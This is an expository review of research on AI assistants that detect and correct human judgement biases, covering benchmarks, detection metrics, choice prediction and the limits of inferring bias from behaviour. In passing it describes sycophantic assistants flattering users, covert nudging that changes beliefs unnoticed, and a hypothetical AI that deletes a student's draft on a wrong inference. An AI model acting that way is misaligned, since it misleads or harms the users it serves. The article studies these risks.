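# AI correction of human judgement biases: detection, debiasing and the risks to human reasoning

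## What a judgement bias is and where a machine can step in

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of a person's judgement from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or what later turned out to be true. Psychologists have catalogued these biases since the early 1970s and have tried to correct them mostly with training, warnings and better-arranged choices. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have added another possible remedy, because people now type out their plans and doubts to an assistant. An assistant here is an AI system that a person consults, or that comments on the person's reasoning, while the person still decides. By following that reasoning, it could in principle detect a bias and offset it.

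### Bias and random error

The important word in the definition is "systematic". Suppose two groups of five members guess the attendance at their club's annual meeting, and 100 people come.

| | Guesses | Average guess | Average size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 118, 119, 120, 121, 122 | 120 | 20 |
| Group B | 75, 85, 90, 120, 130 | 100 | 20 |

Both groups miss by 20 on average, but for different reasons. Everyone in Group A guesses too high by about the same amount, which is bias. Group B's guesses fall on both sides of the truth and the errors cancel out, which is random error. The average squared error always equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean). This is 20² + 2 = 402 for Group A, nearly all of it from bias, and 0² + 450 = 450 for Group B, all of it from random error. Subtracting 20 from every guess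 corrects Group A's bias but makes Group B less accurate. Averaging the guesses gives the right answer for Group B but still gives 120 for Group A.

The guess of 120 appears in both groups, so someone who saw only that guess couldn't tell whether bias or scatter had produced it. Bias shows up as a pattern across many people, many occasions or two versions of the same question, but an assistant often sees only one person making one decision.

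Judgement bias is easily confused with other kinds of bias. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, point out that researchers on judgement use "bias" for the undue influence of irrelevant information, while researchers on relations between groups use it for favouring one social group over another. Computer scientists also speak of AI bias, a systematic slant in a system's output. Von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, argues that human and AI bias may amplify or weaken each other when both are present in a conversation.

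### The biases that recur in the research

The modern idea of a judgement bias comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people judge probabilities and quantities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which are usually useful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. They compared this to judging distance by eye. A blurred object is usually further away than a sharp one, so clarity is a fair guide, but on a hazy day everything looks further away than it is. The bias is the predictable error that occurs when a heuristic doesn't fit the situation, not the heuristic itself.

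The list has grown a great deal since; Axt and To note that Wikipedia has more than 200 entries. Eight of them matter here.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10 and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Overconfidence is being surer than one's knowledge warrants. In most studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98 per cent of the time, but the true value fell outside the range in about 30 per cent of the problems.

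The sunk cost effect occurs when money, time or effort that can't be recovered influences a choice about what to do next. The decoy effect occurs when a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. One scenario in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), offers a magazine online for £43, in print for £92, or in both formats for £92. There is little reason to choose print alone, but its presence makes the £92 bundle look like a bargain.

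Framing is a shift in choice that occurs when the same options are described differently, for example when a restaurant's distance is given in minutes instead of miles. Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the existing arrangement. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, found both biases among 1,648 people who made choices in a chatbot conversation. A mentally demanding exchange just before the choice strengthened the biases in some of the problems, so a conversation with an assistant can itself make people's choices more biased.

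Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to dismiss what contradicts it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by how good it was at the time. In another of BIT's scenarios, a taxi driver chooses between a route that makes 11 per cent of drivers late and one that makes 15 per cent late. The driver takes the better route, gets stuck behind a truck, and must choose again for the next trip. Switching routes because of that one delay would be outcome bias.

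Knowing about a bias often fails to remove it. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of psychologists who knew the large literature on how poorly selection interviews predict performance, yet still felt considerable confidence in their own predictions from interviews. Rewarding people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect either. People do have some awareness of their biases, though. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues put 727 people through tasks that induce well-known biases, then asked how far each bias had swayed them. The answers correlated with the real influence at between 0.3 and 0.45. This insight was partial, and participants reported it only after the bias had affected their judgement.

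Tversky and Kahneman also offered a reason why people learn so little from experience here. To discover that only half of their "90 per cent certain" predictions come true, people would have to keep a tally of predictions sorted by stated confidence, and hardly anyone does. Software is good at keeping such tallies, which is one of the better arguments for involving a machine.

### What makes a judgement wrong

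Calling a judgement biased means comparing it with a standard. Under the definition in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026), a bias produces deviation from a standard that someone has adopted, openly or tacitly. The rule or outcome used for the comparison is usually called the normative standard, and researchers use several kinds.

Logic and probability theory supply one. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer and not a lawyer. Some participants learned that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, says:

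odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence in the sketch

The sketch is the same in both conditions, so its strength as evidence cancels out when they are compared, leaving only the ratio of the starting odds, (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 5.4. Participants should have given odds more than five times higher in the first condition, whatever the sketch contained, but they gave essentially the same answers in both. This standard is powerful because the experimenters could apply it without knowing who was really an engineer.

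Another standard is self-consistency. If a person prefers one plan under one description and the rival plan under an equivalent description, at least one of the choices conflicts with the person's own preferences, and an outsider can see this without judging which plan is better. But consistency alone is a weak test. Tversky and Kahneman imagine someone who expects tails more strongly after each run of heads. That person's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with each other and still conflict with something the person probably believes, that earlier tosses don't affect later ones.

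The remaining standard is later outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated at the 70 per cent level if it rains on seven in ten of the days they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. This test needs many cases. One missed flight is almost no evidence about a route that makes 11 per cent of drivers late, and treating it as proof would repeat the taxi driver's mistake.

The standards can disagree, and some researchers dispute whether many of these biases are errors. The best option can also depend on a person's own preferences, such as appetite for risk. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias and left out studies where this was the case. That is sensible for a review, but an assistant cannot do the same, because a large share of what people bring to it depends on such preferences.

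### A room already paid for

In one case from BIT's experiment, a volunteer pays a non-refundable £300 to book a hotel conference room for a club's annual meeting. A week later, the local library offers its new meeting space free to community groups. Both rooms fit the group and take the same time to set up, and the library has better facilities and more convenient parking, but the volunteer keeps the hotel booking.

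The £300 is gone in either case. Neither room costs anything more and the library's is better, so the meeting should move if only future costs and benefits count. BIT gave other participants a version with a £30 deposit already paid and £270 still due on the day. Comparing the two versions is meant to reveal the sunk cost effect, but the comparison is slightly confounded because leaving the hotel in the second version presumably also saves £270, which is a good reason to leave.

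A machine needs some information before it can correct the volunteer. It may have only a typed remark, for instance that it would be a waste not to use a room that cost £300. With wider access, it could also use the volunteer's past choices or records of how earlier decisions turned out.

The assistant then has to infer a bias from what it observed. The remark about waste suggests sunk cost, but the volunteer may already have sent out invitations with the hotel's address, or may doubt that a brand-new room will be ready in time, and may mention the £300 only because it is the quickest thing to say. Reporting a sunk cost error would then be a false alarm. Some tools assess the text instead of the person. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents a browser extension that looks for wording likely to trigger cognitive biases as a reader scrolls through a page. It can have a language model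 rewrite the passage, and the reader can restore the original. This inference is easier because all the evidence is on the page, but finding a trigger in the text does not show that it has biased this reader.

The next step is to choose an intervention. Debiasing, broadly, is any intervention meant to reduce a bias's effect on a judgement or decision. Fasolo and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for training, warnings and feedback that work through the decision-maker's own thinking. They distinguish it from choice architecture, in which somebody else identifies the less biased option and rearranges the situation so that people pick it without extra effort. Of their 100 experiments, 32 tested debiasing in the narrow sense, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined them. None compared the two approaches directly, so a designer can find little evidence in this literature for choosing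 between them.

An AI system could intervene in the volunteer's case in roughly these ways:

- It could decide, by cancelling the hotel and booking the library. At that point it is no longer an assistant in the sense used here.
- It could advise, by recommending the library and explaining that the £300 is lost whichever room the club uses.
- It could prompt reflection, by asking which room the volunteer would pick if both had been free from the start.

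BIT built the last two into its experiment, with one chatbot that gave advice and another that was told to withhold answers and encourage people to think the problem through. These approaches differ partly in how much the machine has to know. To decide or advise well, it needs to know the right answer, which may depend on facts the volunteer has not mentioned. A question about two free rooms is useful even if the assistant doesn't know about the invitations, because the volunteer can supply that fact. Some conversations of this kind, however, steer the user towards a particular choice, and to the user they might look much like those that leave the choice open. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), which presents a chatbot for reflection before a decision, contrasts its aim with that of an earlier system, which modelled users' beliefs and concerns to steer them in this way.

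The last stage is the effect on the person. The immediate effect is whether the volunteer moves the meeting. Later, the same volunteer might hold a ticket to a film with terrible reviews, or sit on a committee that has spent two years on a failing project, perhaps with no assistant at hand. The volunteer may have learned something from the correction that helps with these decisions, or may have learned only to leave them to the assistant.

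### Where the risks enter

An assistant that corrects biases can go wrong at the inference stage by raising a false alarm or missing a bias. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can also lead to bad advice. For example, if the volunteer wants to keep the hotel, the assistant may supply a respectable reason for keeping it. The harm occurs only after the intervention, if the volunteer follows bad advice when unaided judgement would have done better. This is over-reliance, and it can happen in a single decision.

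Losing the ability to reason unaided takes longer and starts with cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an external aid. Jacomuzzi and colleagues therefore distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour during the interaction, from deskilling, in which a person loses an ability over time or fails to develop it. Good advice does not prevent deskilling, because a volunteer who is always given the right answer about sunk costs may never have to work one out.

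Some interventions can change a person's beliefs without their noticing, so this risk arises when the intervention is chosen. The volunteer can argue with an open recommendation. But an assistant that only lists the library first, or describes the hotel a little less warmly, may move the meeting just as effectively, and the volunteer would remember the move as their own idea.

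## Finding biases in what people write and say

Language models often sort text into categories, such as complaints and praise in customer reviews. An assistant could look for biases in the same way, for instance by labelling the volunteer's remark about wasting a £300 room as "sunk cost". It could also use the conversation so far to predict which way a person will lean before they choose. Researchers have tried both approaches, with better results for whole articles and groups of people than for single sentences and individuals.

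### From a codebook to a score

Labelling starts with a codebook, a document that defines each label and its limits. The codebook for *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), a benchmark for passages that may bias a reader, has an entry for each of nine biases. Each entry gives a definition, the psychological mechanism, the wording that signals the bias, an example that qualifies and one that doesn't. Mentioning an expert isn't enough for a passage to be labelled as authority bias; the expert's credentials must stand in for evidence. A passage in which a "leading nutrition expert" merely warns that a new baby formula is dangerous qualifies, but one in which the same expert reports a 12 per cent rise in adverse outcomes from a published study does not.

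Human annotators then apply the codebook independently to a set of texts, and someone resolves their disagreements. The agreed labels form the gold standard. The model receives a prompt with short definitions, the text and a format for its answer. A zero-shot test uses only this prompt, while a few-shot test adds several texts with their correct labels. Researchers compare the model's labels with the gold standard. They also compare the annotators' original labels with each other to see how well careful people do the same task.

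Simply counting agreements would be misleading. If a bias is rare, two annotators who hardly ever use the label will agree on almost every text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the label at random at their own usual rate. If those rates are p_A and p_B, then p_e = p_A·p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In BAIT, one annotator found the bandwagon effect, an appeal to what most people believe, in 3 of 50 articles, and the other in 4. They agreed on 45 articles, or 90 per cent, including 44 in which neither found the effect. Chance alone would have produced 87 per cent agreement, so kappa was only 0.23.

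The other common measure, F1, ignores cases where neither the model's output nor the gold standard has the label. It uses three counts: true positives (TP), labels found in both; false positives (FP), labels found only in the model's output; and false negatives (FN), labels found only in the gold standard.

precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall = TP / (TP + FN)
F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of a model's flags that are correct, recall is the share of real cases it finds, and F1, which combines the two, is low if either is low. Suppose a text has ten biased passages and a model flags eight passages, four of them correctly. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44.

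### Nine triggers in fifty news articles

BAIT uses English news articles on subjects such as COVID-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. Fettach and De Bie look for "cognitive bias triggers", which are passages whose wording can set off a bias in a reader.

| Trigger | What the passage does | Articles containing it (of 50) | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory truth | Repeats a claim, which makes it seem truer | 45 | 0.55 |
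| Negativity bias | Gives harm or loss more weight than the facts support | 23 | 0.47 |
| Authority bias | Uses credentials in place of evidence | 19 | 0.56 |
| Illusory correlation | Implies a causal link without support | 16 | 0.60 |
| Stereotyping | Presumes that members of a group share fixed traits | 14 | 0.53 |
| Hindsight bias | Makes a past outcome look as if it had been obvious | 11 | 0.63 |
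| Bandwagon effect | Offers popularity as a reason to believe | 7 | 0.23 |
| Identifiable victim effect | Lets one vivid case crowd out the wider evidence | 7 | 0.62 |
| Declinism | Compares the present with an idealised past | 6 | 0.56 |

The two annotators, one trained in psychology and the other in linguistics, did two calibration rounds before they began. Their average kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement. When they marked the exact words, or spans, that carried a trigger, their average F1 against each other was 0.50. Some of the disagreement was about how strict to be. One found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. Fettach then reviewed every label and settled the differences, so one person's judgement shaped the whole gold standard.

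Six models took the test: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. With ten labelled articles in the prompt, they scored an F1 of between 0.64 and 0.69 at naming the triggers an article contained, close to the 0.75 the annotators scored against each other. Illusory truth inflates these scores because it occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. A program that reported it every time would score 0.95 on that trigger, while the models averaged 0.89. The models got an article's complete set of triggers right at most 13 per cent of the time, whereas the two annotators chose the same complete set 36 per cent of the time.

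Identifying the biased passages was much harder. The best model, Grok 4.5, reached an F1 of 0.22, while the annotators scored 0.50 when compared with each other. With illusory truth excluded, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.16 and the annotators 0.44. For an assistant, the passage-level score matters more than the article-level score, because a person can only check an accusation of bias if it comes with the words that prompted it.

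With ten examples, the models over-reported three biases that have easy surface cues. On average, they reported negativity bias (cued by alarming words) in 39 articles where the gold standard had 23, authority bias (cued by a cited expert) in 30 where it had 19, and declinism (cued by a mention of the past) in 10.5 where it had 6. About 61 per cent of the passages that the models marked for these three triggers were ones that no annotator had marked for anything. Of the unmarked passages flagged for negativity bias, 59 per cent contained a negative word, compared with 20 per cent of random stretches of text. In one article with no triggers, all six models flagged a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias. Hindsight bias, which has no such obvious cue, was under-reported. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in fewer than 2 articles on average, out of the 11 that contained it.

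The models might well score higher with more guidance. They were given one-line definitions, while the annotators had the full codebook, and Fettach and De Bie did not request any reasoning mode. GPT-5.6 also lost points because about 13 per cent of its answers in the ten-example test were unusable and were counted as finding nothing.

Fettach and De Bie had to leave out confirmation bias, and more guidance would not help with it, because whether an article feeds it depends on what the reader already believes. The same column against a new tax may confirm one reader's view and challenge another's. BAIT's nine triggers do not include sunk cost or anchoring either, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a model could have spotted the volunteer's error.

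A wider gap separates BAIT from an assistant that corrects its user, because BAIT's labels describe a text's probable effect on a typical reader. Fettach and De Bie told the annotators not to infer what the writer intended. A journalist can repeat a weak claim five times without believing it, so finding the repetition would reveal a risk to the reader but not whether the journalist's own thinking is biased.

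### A detector in the browser

Vigil, a browser extension by Kang and colleagues from the same university as BAIT, is meant to protect readers. It underlines a suspect passage, names the bias and gives an explanation. Users can run a simple keyword matcher or a small language model inside the browser, or send the text to a larger model elsewhere.

Kang and colleagues had no benchmark for bias triggers, so they tested Vigil on news articles labelled for propaganda techniques. They matched each of 14 techniques to a bias it might exploit, for instance repetition to the illusory truth effect. With GPT-4o and the prompt Vigil uses, F1 was 0.53 and precision 0.63, which implies a recall of about 0.46. More than a third of the labels Vigil assigned were wrong, and it missed over half of the techniques it should have found. Kang and colleagues deliberately accepted the misses because they judged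 that false alarms damage users' trust more. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users.

BAIT also gives reason to doubt that propaganda techniques can stand in for bias triggers. Fettach and De Bie compared their labels with a related set of persuasion techniques that other researchers had marked in 32 of the same articles. Six of the nine triggers had a natural counterpart, but agreement on five of these was low, with a kappa between 0.05 and 0.24. Of the 12 articles labelled with authority bias, only 3 were also labelled "appeal to authority". A good score at detecting persuasion techniques may therefore be weak evidence that a system can detect bias triggers.

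Kang and colleagues also did not measure whether the rewritten passages remove the trigger while keeping the original meaning, or whether using Vigil changes what people believe and decide. Whether the meaning survives matters most in Vigil's automatic mode, which can hide each new item until a model has rewritten it. Readers can restore the original, but they see the model's version first, even when the flag was a false alarm.

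### Evidence about the writer's own thinking

Some studies look for bias in the person who wrote the text. Lemieux, Behr and colleagues (2025) report the highest scores, in *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering*. They gave Mixtral, an open-weight model, detailed prompts that followed the logic of six biases and fallacies. On 4,321 texts from sources such as social media, speeches and academic papers, its accuracy was between 96 and 100 per cent. In a second round it scored at least 99 per cent on every category. On circular reasoning it got all 373 texts right, while the same model with a plain prompt got 209 right and the larger Llama 3 70B got 150.

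There are reasons to doubt these figures. The annotators saw the model's answer and judged whether it was correct, and it is easier to agree with an answer than to label a text from scratch. Most of the texts in the second round did not contain the bias in question, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right more than half the time. Lemieux and colleagues do not report precision, recall or kappa, which would have exposed this problem. They also describe 305 texts per category in the second round, but their results cover between 349 and 373.

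The categories also make the task easier than it sounds. Straw man arguments, circular reasoning and false causality are flaws in an argument, so a careful reader can often find them in the text. Confirmation bias is harder to identify this way, because a paragraph that mentions only favourable evidence might come from someone who looked for nothing else, or from someone who looked hard for opposing evidence and found none.

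Seeing a model's answer first may make annotators agree more, though the effect is hard to isolate. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of comments that covert AI agents had posted in a field experiment, a model also labelled cognitive biases before two people checked the labels. The checkers agreed at a kappa of 0.835, far above the 0.53 of BAIT's annotators, who started from unmarked text. The texts and categories were different, so the starting point may not explain the whole gap. The people and the model disagreed most about emotional comments, which the people tended to code as biased while the model applied a stricter rule. In BAIT, by contrast, the models were too quick to react to negative language.

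Better evidence on writers comes from mental health research. Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking that often accompany depression and anxiety, such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never find a job. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, studied 2,530 messages that people had written to therapists. Earlier annotators had agreed on the type of distortion only 33.7 per cent of the time. *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025) gives this disagreement as a likely reason why detectors score poorly on the same messages, since a model can't reliably reproduce labels that people don't agree on.

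Sharma and colleagues sought more consistent labels by asking the same model five times and keeping the answers that recurred. GPT-4's answers agreed across runs with a kappa of 0.78, but consistent labels can still be wrong. One mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. In all five runs, GPT-4 labelled this "personalization", which means taking undue responsibility for outside events. GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five runs, so at least one model was wrong every time.

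Three psychology experts then examined 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed, without knowing which label came from which source. They split almost evenly between the two, and agreement among the experts themselves was low (kappa = 0.20). Sharma and colleagues convincingly attribute this to the messages, many of which describe events and feelings but not the thoughts that followed. A therapist would normally ask about those thoughts before naming a distortion. An assistant in a conversation can ask too, which gives it an advantage over any detector that must decide from a finished text.

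Early results are weak for physical signals, which might reveal thoughts that people don't write or say. Alebachew and Brown (2024), in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review*, describe an earlier experiment that recorded eye movements, skin conductance and brain activity while people read statements for or against their own opinions. The best classifier was right 55 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent.

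### How much to trust a flag

Even a detector that performs well on paper can be wrong about half the time it speaks up. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of biased passages and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones, and that 10 per cent of all passages are biased. Out of 1,000 passages:

- 100 are biased, and the detector flags 80 of them.
- 900 are sound, and the detector flags 90 of them.

That makes 170 flags, of which 80 (about 47 per cent) are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of bias before the flag are 1 to 9, and a flag is eight times as likely for a biased passage as for a sound one (0.8 ÷ 0.1), so the odds after it are 8 to 9.

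The result depends on how common the bias is. If half of all passages were biased, 89 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right, but if only 2 per cent were biased, 14 per cent would be. A precision score from a test set full of biased examples will therefore overstate how often flags are right in ordinary conversation if bias is rarer there. Anyone who trusts a flag because the detector catches 80 per cent of cases is ignoring the starting odds, as people did with the engineers and lawyers.

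When bias is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching extra cases. In the original example, catching every biased passage would raise the share of correct flags only from 47 to 53 per cent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 64 per cent. This supports Vigil's preference for precision, however users feel about false alarms. Since a flagged passage has only a 47 per cent chance of containing a sunk cost error, an assistant should ask the volunteer why the £300 matters rather than announce that the volunteer has made an error.

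### Predicting choices from a conversation

Pilli and Nallur tested whether a model could predict a biased choice from the conversation leading up to it, rather than detect bias only in finished remarks. Participants first answered a chatbot's questions on a topic such as music. Some got simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare several artists, each described by reference to the previous ones, and remember the details. Each participant then made one choice in one of six problems, each of which had two or three versions that described the options differently.

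Pilli and Nallur measured each bias with Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. The demanding conversation raised the framing effect from 0.21 to 0.73 in a choice between a safe and a risky plan, and from 0.23 to 0.57 in a choice between public transport and a car. It made no clear difference to the framing effect in a third problem, about restaurants. Status quo bias appeared in two of the three problems that tested for it, and mental load did not change it.

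Pilli and Nallur then gave each model a participant's demographic details and the transcript up to the choice, and asked it to answer as that person would. For each of 12 combinations of problem and conversation, they checked whether the model's simulated group matched the human group in showing a bias or not. Newer models were not necessarily better at predicting people. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1-mini matched the human result in 10 of the 12 combinations, GPT-4.1 in 9 and GPT-5 in only 4. The open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, fell in between.

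A match here means that the simulation agreed with people on whether the bias was present, but not necessarily on its size. When people chose between two college jobs after the simple conversation, the status quo effect was 0.46. In GPT-4.1's simulation it was 2.78, meaning nearly every simulated participant followed the wording. GPT-4.1 did worse when told to behave like a person prone to bias, showing a bias in five of the six combinations where people had shown none. An assistant told to look out for biased users might also overestimate bias, although Pilli and Nallur did not test that.

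Other research found the opposite error. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used about 13,000 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10. GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models were asked to predict what people had chosen. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of picking the gamble with the highest expected value (each payoff multiplied by its probability, then added up). People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.61, and the best model, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 0.64.

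People can reasonably depart from expected value, for example by preferring a certain $5 to a gamble. But a model that assumes they follow the rule will mispredict their choices when they don't. Liu and colleagues also had the models infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people draw about each other, because people also assume that others choose rationally. An assistant that makes this assumption could miss a bias altogether. If the volunteer keeps the hotel, the assistant will conclude that the volunteer prefers it.

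The two studies used different models and different tasks, which may explain why one set of models exaggerated human bias and the other underestimated it. Pilli and Nallur used famous problems from psychology, and they acknowledge that these problems may have been in the models' training data, so the models may simply repeat the textbook pattern. Most of the gambles that Liu and colleagues used have no well-known answer. If familiarity with the problems explains the difference, a model may predict bias well in the standard examples and poorly in a new situation such as the volunteer's.

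A test of newer models had a broadly similar result, though it measured the models' own choices rather than how well they predict people's. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium product. The text presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity. All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the text presented it as a treat, as people do.

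Sun and colleagues tested a theory of human choice in which this happens because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. They could check ten of the models for these two changes, and found both in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and wording. Similar choices can therefore come from different processes, and if a model resembles people in one setting, that is weak evidence that it will resemble them in another.

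An assistant that checks a conversation for bias may also become biased by what it reads. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) found that biased remarks from a user made six of eight frontier models more biased in their own answers.

### From a group to one person

Predicting that a group will lean towards the status quo is useful for designing a form or a menu. An assistant that corrects one user needs to know something about that user. Pilli and Nallur also measured how often GPT-4.1 predicted an individual's choice correctly:

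| Choice problem | Problem text only | With personal details | With personal details and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or risky plan (framing) | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Restaurant (framing) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Public transport or car (framing) | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Budget allocation (status quo) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| College job (status quo) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

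Guessing between two options would score about 0.50, so several of these figures are close to chance. The conversation clearly helped GPT-4.1 in two problems, but accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text. The useful information came from the chatbot's side of the transcript, such as how demanding its questions were, rather than from the participants' replies.

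Even a correct prediction of people's choices would not show which of them were biased. Suppose 40 in 100 people choose a plan when it isn't described as the existing arrangement, and 60 in 100 choose it when it is. If the description puts nobody off, it has swayed 20 of those 60, and the other 40 would have chosen the plan anyway. A model with these figures could establish that the group was biased, but could give only a one-in-three chance that any particular person who chose the plan under that description had been swayed.

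Pilli and Nallur could not have told which participants were swayed either, because each person saw only one version of the problem, which kept one answer from influencing the next. Observing the same person under both versions would help, but there are formal limits to what we can infer from even a long record of someone's choices.

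## Why watching someone's choices cannot prove a bias

The volunteer who keeps the £300 hotel room may be making a sunk cost error. But someone who simply likes the hotel would also keep it, and so would someone who doubts that the library's new room will be ready. A hidden trait such as a bias is identifiable if we could in principle use the available data to distinguish it from other explanations. A bias is often unidentifiable from choices alone, and a longer record of them doesn't necessarily help.

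### Three reasons to keep the hotel

The three explanations agree about the booking but differ about what the volunteer would do in other situations:

| Why the volunteer keeps the hotel | If both rooms had been free from the start | If another club reports that the library room works well |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: moving would feel like wasting £300 | Library | Hotel |
| Preference: the volunteer likes the hotel better | Hotel | Hotel |
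| Belief: the library room may not be ready | Hotel | Library |

An assistant that observed both situations could rule out two of the three, but it still couldn't be sure of a bias. Suppose the volunteer would pick the library if both rooms were free, yet stays with the hotel after hearing good reports of the library. The volunteer may be showing the sunk cost bias, where clinging to the £300 is a mistake about how to get a good meeting. But someone who dislikes leaving a paid-for room empty, much as other people dislike throwing away food, would make all the same choices of room, because avoiding waste is part of what they want.

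Choosing the wrong explanation for someone's behaviour can harm them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. An AI system that looked only for short-sightedness might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

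### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem into mathematics. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy, π, is a complete account of what the person does in every situation.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it.
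- The planner, p, turns wants into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's good reasoning and all of their biases.

Explaining a person means finding a planner and a reward that together produce the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching further would add nothing. They then prove that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, they let p be the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

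The volunteer's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting the hotel, wanting the library or wanting the meeting to fail. Whatever an assistant does based on its guess, some goal that fits everything it has seen would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

A natural response is that a planner which ignores what the person wants is absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity favours the absurd explanations. They give three:

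- (p_π, 0): The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π regardless. The volunteer wants nothing and keeps hotel bookings by reflex.
- (p_g, R_π): The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and the planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The volunteer wants exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake.
- (−p_g, −R_π): Both signs are reversed. The volunteer wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

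Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. For any explanation (p, R) that fits the policy, running the planner on the reward yields the policy, and this takes only a short extra piece of code. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd explanations. So, for small constants c₁ and c₂:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁
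K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

The absurd explanations are thus about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic explanation needs more information because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and which departures count as mistakes. This is convincing, since people often disagree about what was irrational in the same behaviour. They also show, without relying on the conjecture, that reversing the signs of any planner and its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't even distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants its opposite.

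They illustrate such a reversal with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to stay in. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing with great confidence. Alice may want to win the money and judge from the odds that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her decision alone doesn't show which explanation is right, though knowing how she reached it would.

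Researchers can still infer biases under the theorem, but they always need an assumption about what people want or how they reason, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

### A user who learns by trial and error

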